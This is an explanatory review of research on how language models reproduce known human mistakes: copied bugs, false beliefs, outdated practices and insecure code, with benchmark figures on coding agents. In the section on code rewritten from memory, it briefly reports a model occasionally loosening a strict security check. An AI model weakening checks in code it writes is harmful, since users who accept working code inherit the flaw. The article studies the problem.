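# Inherited errors: when language models reproduce the known mistakes of the people they learned from

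## What counts as an inherited error?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text, including code, from very large collections of human writing. Those collections contain mistakes, which a model can also learn. An inherited error is a mistake in a model's output that was already common or on record in its human sources and that the model learned from them.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case. A Java file needed to read two outlines, p1 and then p2. The line for the second outline read from p1 by mistake, and programmers later changed it to p2. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to complete the file, it made the same mistake and wrote p1.

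*Dissection of a Bug Dataset* (2018) lists the identical change as bug Chart-11 of Defects4J, a catalogue of real faults from Java projects. It looks like the fault that Kolb reported to the maintainers of JFreeChart, a charting library, in *JCommon 1.0.12 ShapeUtilities.equal(path1,path2)* (2008). A function for comparing two shapes read the same shape twice, so it returned "equal" for any two shapes with the same winding rule (the setting that decides which areas lie inside an outline). The project leader fixed it within days, in June 2008. If this is the same fault, the correct version had been public for more than a decade before GPT-3.5 existed.

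### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that pretraining minimises as

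L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p.

Here p is the distribution of the training text, x is a passage from it, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives that passage. The formula does not depend on whether x is true or whether the code in it works. A file with p1 in the wrong place counts as much as a file with p2. Pretraining is therefore a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to match the behaviour in a set of examples, whether that behaviour is good or bad.

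Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers that experts have written. The objective usually stays the same, so the model still learns to imitate, but from people or other models that the developers have picked.

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model produces its own outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With a preference reward, the score reflects what human raters like. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers commonly train a second model to predict their choices and score the outputs. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With a verifiable reward, the score comes from a check such as a test suite, a known answer or a proof checker. In either case, developers often add a penalty for moving far from the reference model, which is the model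 before RL.

A test of the outline function that compares two different shapes with the same winding rule would fail p1 and pass p2, no matter how many programmers had written p1. But someone has to include that test. The project that released the faulty function Kolb reported did have tests.

### Three forms of inherited error

The p1 line is a plain mistake because it was already wrong when someone typed it. Popular false beliefs also count as inherited errors, and researchers call a model's repetition of them "imitative falsehoods".

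Other inherited errors were good practice when they were written. Old code may call a function that the library's maintainers have since withdrawn, or an old textbook may recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. This text stays in the training data, often in greater quantity than the text that replaced it, and a model that reproduces it today gives bad advice.

Another kind of inherited error is the customary constant, a number that people copy by habit even though a better value is known or they could measure one. A typical example is a default setting that thousands of projects leave unchanged. These are the hardest to call errors, because the program still runs and the number may even be tolerable, but they are faults because nobody chose the number for the task. They are also harder to document. Researchers can often compare a model's output with the correction of a plain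 mistake, and an abandoned practice has a date after which it counts as wrong, but showing that a habitual number is a poor one may take a new experiment.

### Errors that come from somewhere else

A wrong output does not by itself point to a wrong source. Kalai and colleagues prove this for pretraining by assuming that every training example is valid and showing that the model will err all the same. Their argument turns on a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half plausible errors chosen at random, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

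err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The left side is the share of errors in what the model generates. On the right, err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at that threshold, which ordinary pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern links a name to a date, so the model sorts badly for people missing from the training text and must therefore generate many wrong dates, even if every birthday it read was correct.

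Invented errors show a different pattern from inherited ones. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. If it had learned the date from one faulty source, it would more probably have repeated the same date. A theory of invented errors also gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

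Models also make errors because they lack an ability. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It is hard to imagine a human source for that error. The model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher, and to questions unlike anything in the training text. Their example of such a question is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?"

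"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists errors copied from the training text last among its causes of error, under the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". The paper treats the mechanism as self-evident and doesn't analyze it formally, though it notes that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions. Its theorems therefore explain why a model would err even if its training data were perfect, but not how much of a real model's error comes from imperfect data.

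A sampling slip is another kind of error, which Kalai and colleagues mention only when they review earlier work. A model's output depends on a random draw, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 1 the draw follows the learned probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0 the model nearly always gives the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives p2 a probability of 95% and p1 5%. At temperature 1, it will write p1 one time in twenty. Repeating the request or lowering the temperature shows that this is a slip. Slips and inherited errors can overlap, since the 5% may itself come from programmers who wrote p1.

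### Four signs of inheritance, and their limits

The most direct way to test whether an error is inherited would be to remove it from the training text, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. This is usually too expensive for a large model, so researchers mostly rely on indirect signs: the output matches a recorded wrong version, the model makes the error more often when it is more common in the training text, the model identifies the flaw when asked about it, or models with similar training text make the same error.

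Guo and colleagues treat an exact match with the recorded mistake as a sign of memorisation. That would be convincing for a long and unusual passage, but the p1 line differs from the correct one by a single digit, and anyone who copied the line for the first outline and forgot to update all of it might make the same mistake. GPT-3.5 may have stored this file. It may instead have picked up this kind of slip from thousands of other files, which would still be inheritance, though of a habit rather than a specific text. Or it may just tend to repeat text from a line or two above, which would not be inheritance. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that the bugs in generated code often overlap with common human ones, but that would be expected under all three explanations. Comparing older and newer faults helps a little. GPT-4o repeated the exact wrong line in 27.84% of the Defects4J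 tasks and in 6.16% of tasks from a collection of faults dated 2021 to 2023, which fits memorisation, although the two collections differ in more than age.

**Frequency in the training text.** Testing this requires access to the training text. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used small code models whose training text was largely available. They took 16,899 one-statement Java bugs with their fixes and searched for both versions in the main body of code the models had trained on. Neither version appeared for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%. They then gave the models the code preceding each faulty line and had them continue it five times per bug.

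The models wrote the bug more often than the fix in every group, including the group where neither version had appeared in the training text. Having only the bug in the training text raised the rate further, while having only the fix helped little. Wrong numbers, the errors in this study most like customary constants, were among the most sensitive to which version the training text contained. By one measure of preference, Mellum-4B favoured the right number in 27 cases and the wrong one in 8 when the text had contained only the fix, compared with 11 and 10 when it had contained only the bug. These counts are small, but the other two models shifted in the same direction.

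Exposure matters, but it doesn't explain everything, and nobody assigned it at random. When only the buggy version appeared in the training text, the bug had survived an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project) before someone corrected it, compared with 4,735 when neither version appeared. A bug that lasts that long probably looks right, and a model might produce it for the same reason that reviewers missed it. The search also finds only exact stretches of code, so a model may have seen the same mistake in another file even when the search found neither version. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suspect something similar for wrong unary operators (such as a stray or missing "not"), which the models preferred even when the search found only the fix.

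Sampling also complicates the count. The researchers drew completions at temperature 0.8, and they argue that the models often wrote the bug even when they rated the fix as likelier, but this depends on how likelihood is measured. The models rated the fix as likelier in 77–79% of the pairs where only the bug had appeared, if each line is judged by its least probable token. But two of the three models rated the bug as likelier in 56% of those pairs if lines are judged by perplexity, which averages over the whole line.

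If a model can point out a mistake it has just made, it probably didn't make the mistake out of ignorance. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports an experiment in which each model was asked to review the security of programs it had written. Z3, an automated solver, had proved a security flaw in each of the 89 programs, and the models identified the flaw in 70 of them (78.7%). *SPLASH* (2026) also describes security knowledge as present in a capable model but inactive while it writes code. We would expect this from a model that learned to write code the way programmers do and, separately, to review it the way reviewers do.

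A model that catches a flaw when reviewing its own code may have made only a random slip, which a second look would catch just as well. Asking for a security review also invites complaints, and because all 89 programs were flawed, the 78.7% figure doesn't show how often the same models would have objected to sound code. A security prompt also draws general complaints about code quality, which *SPLASH* corrects for by scoring the code under a style-review prompt and subtracting that score. Failure to name a flaw proves even less. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which generally favours review by AI, concedes that a model may have the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it. A model that had absorbed a false belief thoroughly enough would miss the resulting error every time it reviewed its own code.

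**The same error in several models.** Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and argues that question difficulty does not explain it.

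Common training text is an obvious possible reason for models to give the same wrong answers, but there are others. People who write exams try to make some wrong options tempting, so models can easily agree on more than the third of shared misses expected by chance. A model may also have learned from another model's output. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

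*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and lists overlapping text, similar RLHF and similar architecture as possible reasons. The correlations are high partly because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Forecasters who stayed near 50% on every question would show almost identical errors whatever they had read. Kim and colleagues did not measure how much training text their models had in common, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company can measure this.

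## Why does an imitator keep some errors and lose others?

A pretrained model learns how often its sources give each answer, including the wrong ones. If it followed those frequencies, it would make mistakes about as often as its sources do. Many models do better or worse than that, because people often run them at settings that favour the most likely answer, and because the preceding text changes which answer is most likely.

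### Training rewards a match with the sources

The quantity L(p̂) that pretraining minimises is a cross-entropy. For a single question with several possible answers, it becomes

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y),

where p(y) is the share of sources that give answer y, q(y) is the probability that the model gives it, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose 55% of the sources are right and 45% are wrong in the same way. A model that puts 99% on the right answer has a cross-entropy of 2.08 (using natural logarithms), because it pays a heavy penalty every time a source is wrong. A model that puts 55% on the right answer scores 0.69, and no other split gives a lower figure. The same holds for any number of answers: H(p, q) is smallest when q equals p. Training therefore penalises a model for being right more often than its sources.

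Real models only approach this minimum because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of training data. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for the ideal case. It considers a group of sources who all answer the same questions, with each training answer coming from one of them at random. The ideal imitator gives every answer the average of the probabilities that the sources give it. If it answers according to those probabilities, its expected score is the average of the sources' scores, so it may beat a typical source but cannot beat the best one.

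### Lower temperatures turn the average into a vote

Temperature works by raising each learned probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T).

At T = 0.25, for example, sampling raises each probability to the fourth power, so 0.55 becomes 0.0915 and 0.45 becomes 0.0410. After rescaling, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.0410/0.1325, or 31%. The table gives a model's error rate for three groups of sources, assuming it has learned their frequencies exactly.

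| What the sources write | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T = 0.1 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% right, 45% wrong | 45% | 40% | 31% | 12% | 0% |
| 45% right, 55% make one shared error | 55% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 40% right, four different errors at 15% each | 60% | 36% | 7% | 0.02% | 0% |

Sources who are right 40% of the time can thus produce a model that is always right, while sources who are right 45% of the time can produce one that is always wrong, depending on whether their errors agree. Independent errors differ from one source to the next, so the right answer can be the most common one even if it appears less than half the time. But if most of the answers contain the same error, a model at a low enough temperature will repeat it every time.

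Models generate text token by token, so the vote depends on where the different wordings of an answer diverge. Suppose 60% of sources give the right answer, all starting with the same word but continuing in three equally common ways, and 40% give the wrong answer in one fixed wording. Near temperature 0, the model picks the majority's first word and goes on to a right answer. If the three right wordings had differed from the first word on, each would have had only 20%, and the wrong answer would have beaten a correct majority just because everyone who gave it phrased it the same way.

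*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proposes raising the probability of each whole answer to a power instead. This favours a first word with one likely continuation over a first word with many unlikely ones, so in the example it would pick the wrong answer even when the right answers start alike. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to follow this rule and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The rule improved on ordinary low temperature only when the original model was already reasonably well suited to the task. This may be because, as in the table, sharpening helps when the right answer is already the most probable.

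### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the model's most likely answers score higher than that source does. (They define temperature slightly differently, but the definitions agree as T approaches 0.) The most likely answer can be right even when most answers are wrong. This can happen with a single source who knows the right answer but often replaces it with a random one. In a chess position with 30 legal moves and one best move, a player who moves at random nine times in ten still plays the best move 13% of the time and each other move 3% of the time. A model of this player near temperature 0 would play the best move every time. It can also happen with a group of specialists who are each right in their own field and guess at random elsewhere. Together, ten such specialists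 choosing among 30 possible answers would produce the same 13% and 3%.

These proofs treat errors as random guesses, which never concentrate on one wrong answer, so they assume that errors are independent. We need experiments to test whether real people err that way. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on games from Lichess, an online chess site. They made three training sets, which excluded games by players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data included the moves and results but no ratings, and the networks learned only to predict the next character of a game record.

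At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper also gives about 1450 for the first. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues then used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate the 1000-cap network's chance of winning after each of its moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the familiar picture of weak players, who play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move remains the network's most likely choice.

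The network with the 1500 cap did not beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity: in positions that occurred often enough to measure, the players' choices varied less as the cap rose. But this compares only three training sets and excludes most middle-game positions, which are too rare to measure. The network may also have been too small. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size on Lichess games with an average rating of 1690 and judged it weaker than that average. A network of this size may be unable to play much above a rating of around 1500, which would also explain why the two successful networks ended up so close in rating. Those two networks still exceeded their caps of 1000 and 1300, but the failure at 1500 is weak evidence about diversity.

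Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved the scores of several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages. They stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### A direct test of random and consistent errors

Researchers can't control the errors in human chess games, but they can in training text they write themselves. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Both versions had as many correct solutions as wrong ones, so a perfect imitator would assign the correct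 solution a probability of 50%.

An 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors gave the correct solution 59.0%, measured against every error the generator could have produced. When trained on the false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. When the models wrote out their most likely solutions to 500 test problems, the one trained on random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained on the false rule got 35.5%. The model preferred the false solution more often when the false rule was more common, in 72% of pairs when the rule supplied 60% of the solutions and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

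Random errors thus lost some ground even before the temperature was lowered. When each problem had four different random errors, correct solutions made up a fifth of the text, but the model gave them 36.1% of the probability. The cross-entropy argument does not predict this, since a perfect imitator would stay at 20%. A natural explanation is that a model must memorise random errors one by one, whereas a single rule covers all the correct solutions. Krestnikov tried to confirm a version of this idea, that models prefer whatever compresses better, but withdrew the claim after the experiments designed to support it turned out to measure something else.

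The contrast between random and consistent errors has exceptions. On the main set of problems, models smaller than 86 million parameters did not favor the correct solution even over random errors, though they were still more accurate when they wrote out solutions. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, did worse than the correct solution, which scored 55.6% against it. Krestnikov found the same broad contrast in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but the problems were artificial and the models far smaller than commercial ones.

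### Asking many times

Another way to find a model's likeliest answer is to ask the same question many times and keep the most common reply. This works for the same reason as a low temperature, and it fails in the same cases. The Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, holds that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a correction for errors that are not independent:

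N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Here N is the number of attempts, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and N_eff is the equivalent number of independent attempts. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones.

Asking several models instead of one should help less if they have learned the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that models often share wrong answers, especially when they have the same base architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because weaker models would lower the vote's accuracy even if their errors were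 unrelated.

Models that reason in writing before they answer make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are more often the same from one attempt to the next. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. On a set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 50.9% of the time with reasoning and 37.9% without it. Across all the tests, reasoning cut by a factor of 2.7 the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right. The repeated errors need not come from human sources, since a model can make the same miscalculation twice. But whatever its source, an error that is stable across attempts will remain when the most common answer is chosen.

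### Specialists and combined knowledge

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that people often share misconceptions about subjects outside their expertise, so a vote alone is not enough to correct them. They call the effect of the vote "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization".

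To study all three, they made up facts about a fictional world and simulated sources that wrote paragraphs about it. For denoising, they gave each source a random set of correct facts and replaced the rest with random errors. A model that learned from 100 sources, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual sources. The 40%-right row of the table shows the same effect on a smaller scale, with the wrong answers less widely scattered.

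Skill selection depends on people writing more about what they know. Suppose 900 people hold the same false belief about a point of law and mention it once each, while 100 lawyers explain the correct position 20 times each. The training text then contains 2,000 correct statements and 900 false ones, so the model learns the correct answer even though most people are wrong. Whether an error is a majority error for a model therefore depends on its share of the text, not on how many people believe it. In the simulation, sources who knew 1% or 10% of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model if there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about their specialities. However, the simulation appears to have drawn each source's errors at random, so it did not test skill selection against a misconception that everyone shared. Skill selection may also fail on popular subjects, because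 amateurs can write far more than experts.

In skill generalization, a model combines facts that no single source has put together. If one source says who wrote a book and another says where that writer was born, a model could give the birthplace of the book's author. A model with one billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. When the model first wrote out the intermediate fact, it got more than 60% right. In principle, a model could derive a correct answer this way even if most of its sources miss it. But the sources in this experiment never stated anything false, so it remains unclear whether a model can give the correct derived answer when the text states a wrong one outright.

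### Flawed text invites more flaws

The text a model is given contains evidence about who wrote it, and that evidence can change which errors the model reproduces. Suppose careful and careless programmers each write half of all code. The careful ones get a certain line right 90% of the time and the careless ones 30%, so 60% of such lines are right overall. Suppose also that the file already contains a mistake found in 40% of careless programmers' files and 10% of careful programmers' files. There is then an 80% chance that the author is careless, and the chance of a right line falls to 42%. A low temperature, which favors the most likely line, would almost always remove the error if the earlier mistake were absent, but makes the error almost certain when the mistake is present, provided that all the wrong lines are alike.

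Karvonen's chess network shows this effect in its internal activity. The network scored 69.6% against the weakest level of Stockfish in ordinary games, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. One explanation is that it treated the random moves as beginners' play and continued in the same style. To check, Karvonen used a simple classifier that distinguishes weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, based on the network's internal activity. It labelled 99.4% of the games with random openings as weak play. Karvonen then added a pattern that marks strong play to the network's activity, and the score in these games rose to 43.2%. In ordinary games, the same kind of change raised the score only to 72.3%.

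The fall from 69.6% to 16.7% probably has other causes too, since random moves can leave a player in a bad position and produce boards unlike any in the training games. The rise to 43.2% is better evidence because it happened with the same kind of opening. The network could play these positions better than it did, but nothing in its training rewarded doing so, because accurately predicting a weak player's next move means predicting weak moves.

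*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports similar behaviour in Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Codex wrote more bugs after code that contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. The researchers thought confusion from unfamiliar input was unlikely to explain much of this, since Codex had trained on plenty of poor code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models in these tests wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their performance on clean and buggy prompts widened. It calls this "unwanted imitation", in which a model that is better at predicting its training text is also better at predicting when code will be bad.

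In an early study, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured how much a flaw in partial code lowers a model's success rate. They took working Python solutions and reversed a single operator, such as changing + to −. They kept the cases in which the altered program failed its tests, cut the code off at a line after the change, and asked models to finish it. CodeGen-2B-mono, a two-billion-parameter model, produced a working program 54.9% of the time from the original beginning and 3.1% of the time from the altered one. It succeeded 9.3% of the time with no partial code, so a flawed start was worse than none. On a second set, with real mistakes from rejected contest entries, the rate fell from 37.8% to 4.3%.

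When Dinh and colleagues examined the failures, they found that in 90% of instances the model had not reacted to the change. It wrote the usual continuation, which would have been right for the original code but was wrong for the altered code. Most of the failures therefore did not come from imitating a careless programmer, although the numbers look that way. The test design also caused some of the drop, because the researchers kept only changes that broke the original solution. The experiment is still a good example of imitation failing to produce a working result, since the model followed the most common pattern when the code required an uncommon one. It used the context too little, whereas Karvonen's network was misled by using it.

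Errors in their own earlier answers can also make newer models less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to complete the task. They also point out that the history left out the models' reasoning from earlier turns, which may have weakened the influence of the errors.

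A model trained on real text should therefore lose independent errors at low temperatures but keep shared ones, which may become more common in its output than in its sources. Flawed context, such as a repository full of insecure code, should bring back errors that the model avoids in clean context. Outdated functions, customary constants, abandoned treatments and popular false beliefs should persist as long as most of the relevant text still repeats them.

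## Do coding models reproduce known bugs and security flaws?

Programmers keep a record of their corrections, which makes code a good place to look for inherited errors. A researcher can take a file from before a bug fix, cut it off just before the faulty line and have a model write what comes next. The p1/p2 example came from such a test. Programmers now also hand whole features to coding agents, language models that can read and edit files and run commands. In newer studies, researchers therefore have an agent rebuild part of a project that once had a security flaw, and then they attack the result.

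### Completing a line that was once wrong

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind from 63,923 one-statement corrections in 1,000 popular Java projects. They dropped every case in which the programmer had changed anything else, because the other changes could steer a model towards the bug or the fix. Removing duplicates then left 16,899 bugs, apparently the same ones that Al-Kaswan and colleagues later searched for in training text. The Codex, CodeGen and PolyCoder model families wrote the recorded bug up to twice as often as the recorded fix.

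This ratio covers only completions that matched one of the two versions. The researchers checked a sample of the other completions by hand and found that most were equivalent to neither version. The test uses only lines that a programmer got wrong, and such bugs occur about once in 1,600 lines, so the ratio is not an error rate for everyday programming. The bugs that Codex reproduced had taken programmers longer to fix. Adding automatically generated comments to the preceding code improved the ratio for most models, and with Codex even comments based on the buggy code helped.

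Guo and colleagues ran a similar test with 546 defects from Defects4J and seven models. Of the lines GPT-4o wrote, 151 matched the fix exactly, 152 matched the old bug exactly, 26 were closer to the fix, 32 were closer to the bug, and 185 resembled neither. The 152 exact copies of the bug are 27.84% of all the lines but 82.61% of the 184 that the study counts as buggy. The paper gives 44.44% as the average of this second share across the seven models, but its own counts give 39.8% (415 of 1,043 buggy lines).

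The researchers classified lines by their text, without running the code, and counted a line as buggy if it was closer to the bug than to the fix. Where the two versions differ by only a few characters, a model that writes roughly the right line but has learned nothing about the bug would produce lines counted as buggy about as often as correct. The headline finding, that the models wrote correct and buggy lines in almost equal numbers (1,054 and 1,043), is therefore weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems. The exact matches are more informative, and in those the models reproduced the fix 495 times and the bug 415 times.

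The models did worse on these lines than on similar lines with no recorded bug. GPT-4, for example, wrote the exact correct line 12.27% of the time, compared with 29.85% for the lines with no recorded bug. But lines where programmers make mistakes are probably harder for anyone to write correctly, so copying may not explain the whole difference.

Reasoning models are slow at completing single lines, so Guo and colleagues left them out of the main test and tried only DeepSeek-R1 separately. It wrote the exact fix 76 times and the exact bug 65 times. By the looser measure, it wrote 192 correct lines and 178 buggy ones. The researchers conclude that reasoning models still struggle with this kind of code. One model is weak evidence for that, and DeepSeek-R1 copied the old bug less than half as often as GPT-4o did.

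They also tried a form of voting that kept the completion most similar to those of the other models. On average, only 51.0% of the chosen lines that resembled either version were correct, which would be consistent with the models sharing errors.

### Working programs that keep the old flaw

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts adapted from their own companies' Java code. They removed the flawed code and had an agent write it again from a description that said what the code should do but never mentioned security. Each vulnerability became three tasks: fill in the affected functions (155 lines removed on average), rewrite the affected files (1,782 lines), or rebuild a larger part of the project (4,120 lines). One set of hidden tests checks whether the finished program works,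 and another tries the original attack on it.

The table gives the results for all 450 tasks, including those from a second run in which the instructions ended with a sentence asking for secure code. That run covered only four models.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
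| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

Claude Fable 5, the best model without a reminder, produced 410 working programs, but 297 of them (72%) failed the security tests. A user who accepted code because it worked would usually have accepted a security flaw too.

These figures don't measure how much everyday AI-written code is insecure. Every task comes from code in which programmers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured public cases with large projects and long fixes. On 80 shorter tasks, *SPLASH* reports that 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were insecure, compared with 72% here. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions, although it ranked only in the middle of the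 models tested.

### Code rewritten from memory

The security experts also read 20 failed attempts by each model. They found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the flaw, and occasionally loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5 repeated the original code word for word, flaw included, more often than any other model. The agents could not have looked the code up, because they had no internet access and Wu and colleagues had removed compiled copies, cached packages and the project's version history.

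Long word-for-word passages are stronger evidence of memorisation than the p1 line, but the paper gives no count of them. The experts also read only failures, so their audit can't show how often a model remembered a corrected version and passed.

A short match between a model's code and a known bug is hard to interpret, as a task from the image library libheif shows. The original code took the first item from a list without checking whether the list was empty. Five models included a check. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code with the same structure as the flawed original, and its code crashed on malformed images. The model may have reproduced the original from its training data, but forgetting that a list can be empty is also an easy mistake to make without having seen the original.

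If the surrounding code leads a model back to the original, removing more of that code should help. Wu and colleagues' figures for all 150 vulnerabilities are mixed, although they write that security stayed level or improved for every model as the task grew. Between the smallest and largest tasks, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 20.0% to 30.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 22.0% to 26.7% for Claude Fable 5, but fell from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

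Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fall came from a drop in its share of working programs, from 84.0% to 61.3%. A fairer comparison uses only the vulnerabilities for which a model produced working code at all three sizes. On those, the secure share rose for five of the six models and fell by one point for GLM-5.3.

Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the original structure, whereas an agent building a whole module chooses how data moves and where to check it. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the two models that most clearly repeated original code, also gained the most from the larger tasks. The surrounding code may help a model recall the original, which would explain this result, but the study did not test that explanation.

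### Newer models are safer, but not in every respect

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared 32 models from seven families over three successive generations. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 short programming tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. The researchers measured

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure.

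In the newest generation, the gap for a family's main model ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap had been 30 points two generations earlier. Google's gap hardly changed, because the share of working programs rose from 69% to 94% and the share of working and secure programs rose by about as much. In every family, the newest main model wrote more programs that were both working and secure than the first did.

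Two flaws persisted in almost every model. Both occur when a program copies an outsider's text into a log or web header without removing the line breaks, which lets the outsider add false entries. The fix takes one step, and GPT-5 included it in more than half of its working programs for web headers, although its successor lost part of that gain. Santos de Moura and colleagues call these omissions a blind spot of the whole field. If public code usually omits the step, that would explain why separately trained model families all omit it, but the researchers did not search any training text to check.

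Some old kinds of flaw became more common in newer models, and an average improvement can hide this. In one task, earlier models wrote code that searched for a user's words as plain text. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the words as a search pattern with special symbols, and a hostile user can write a pattern that takes extremely long to process. OpenAI's newest models also sometimes wrote code that read beyond the end of a block of memory, which GPT-4o had never done in these tests.

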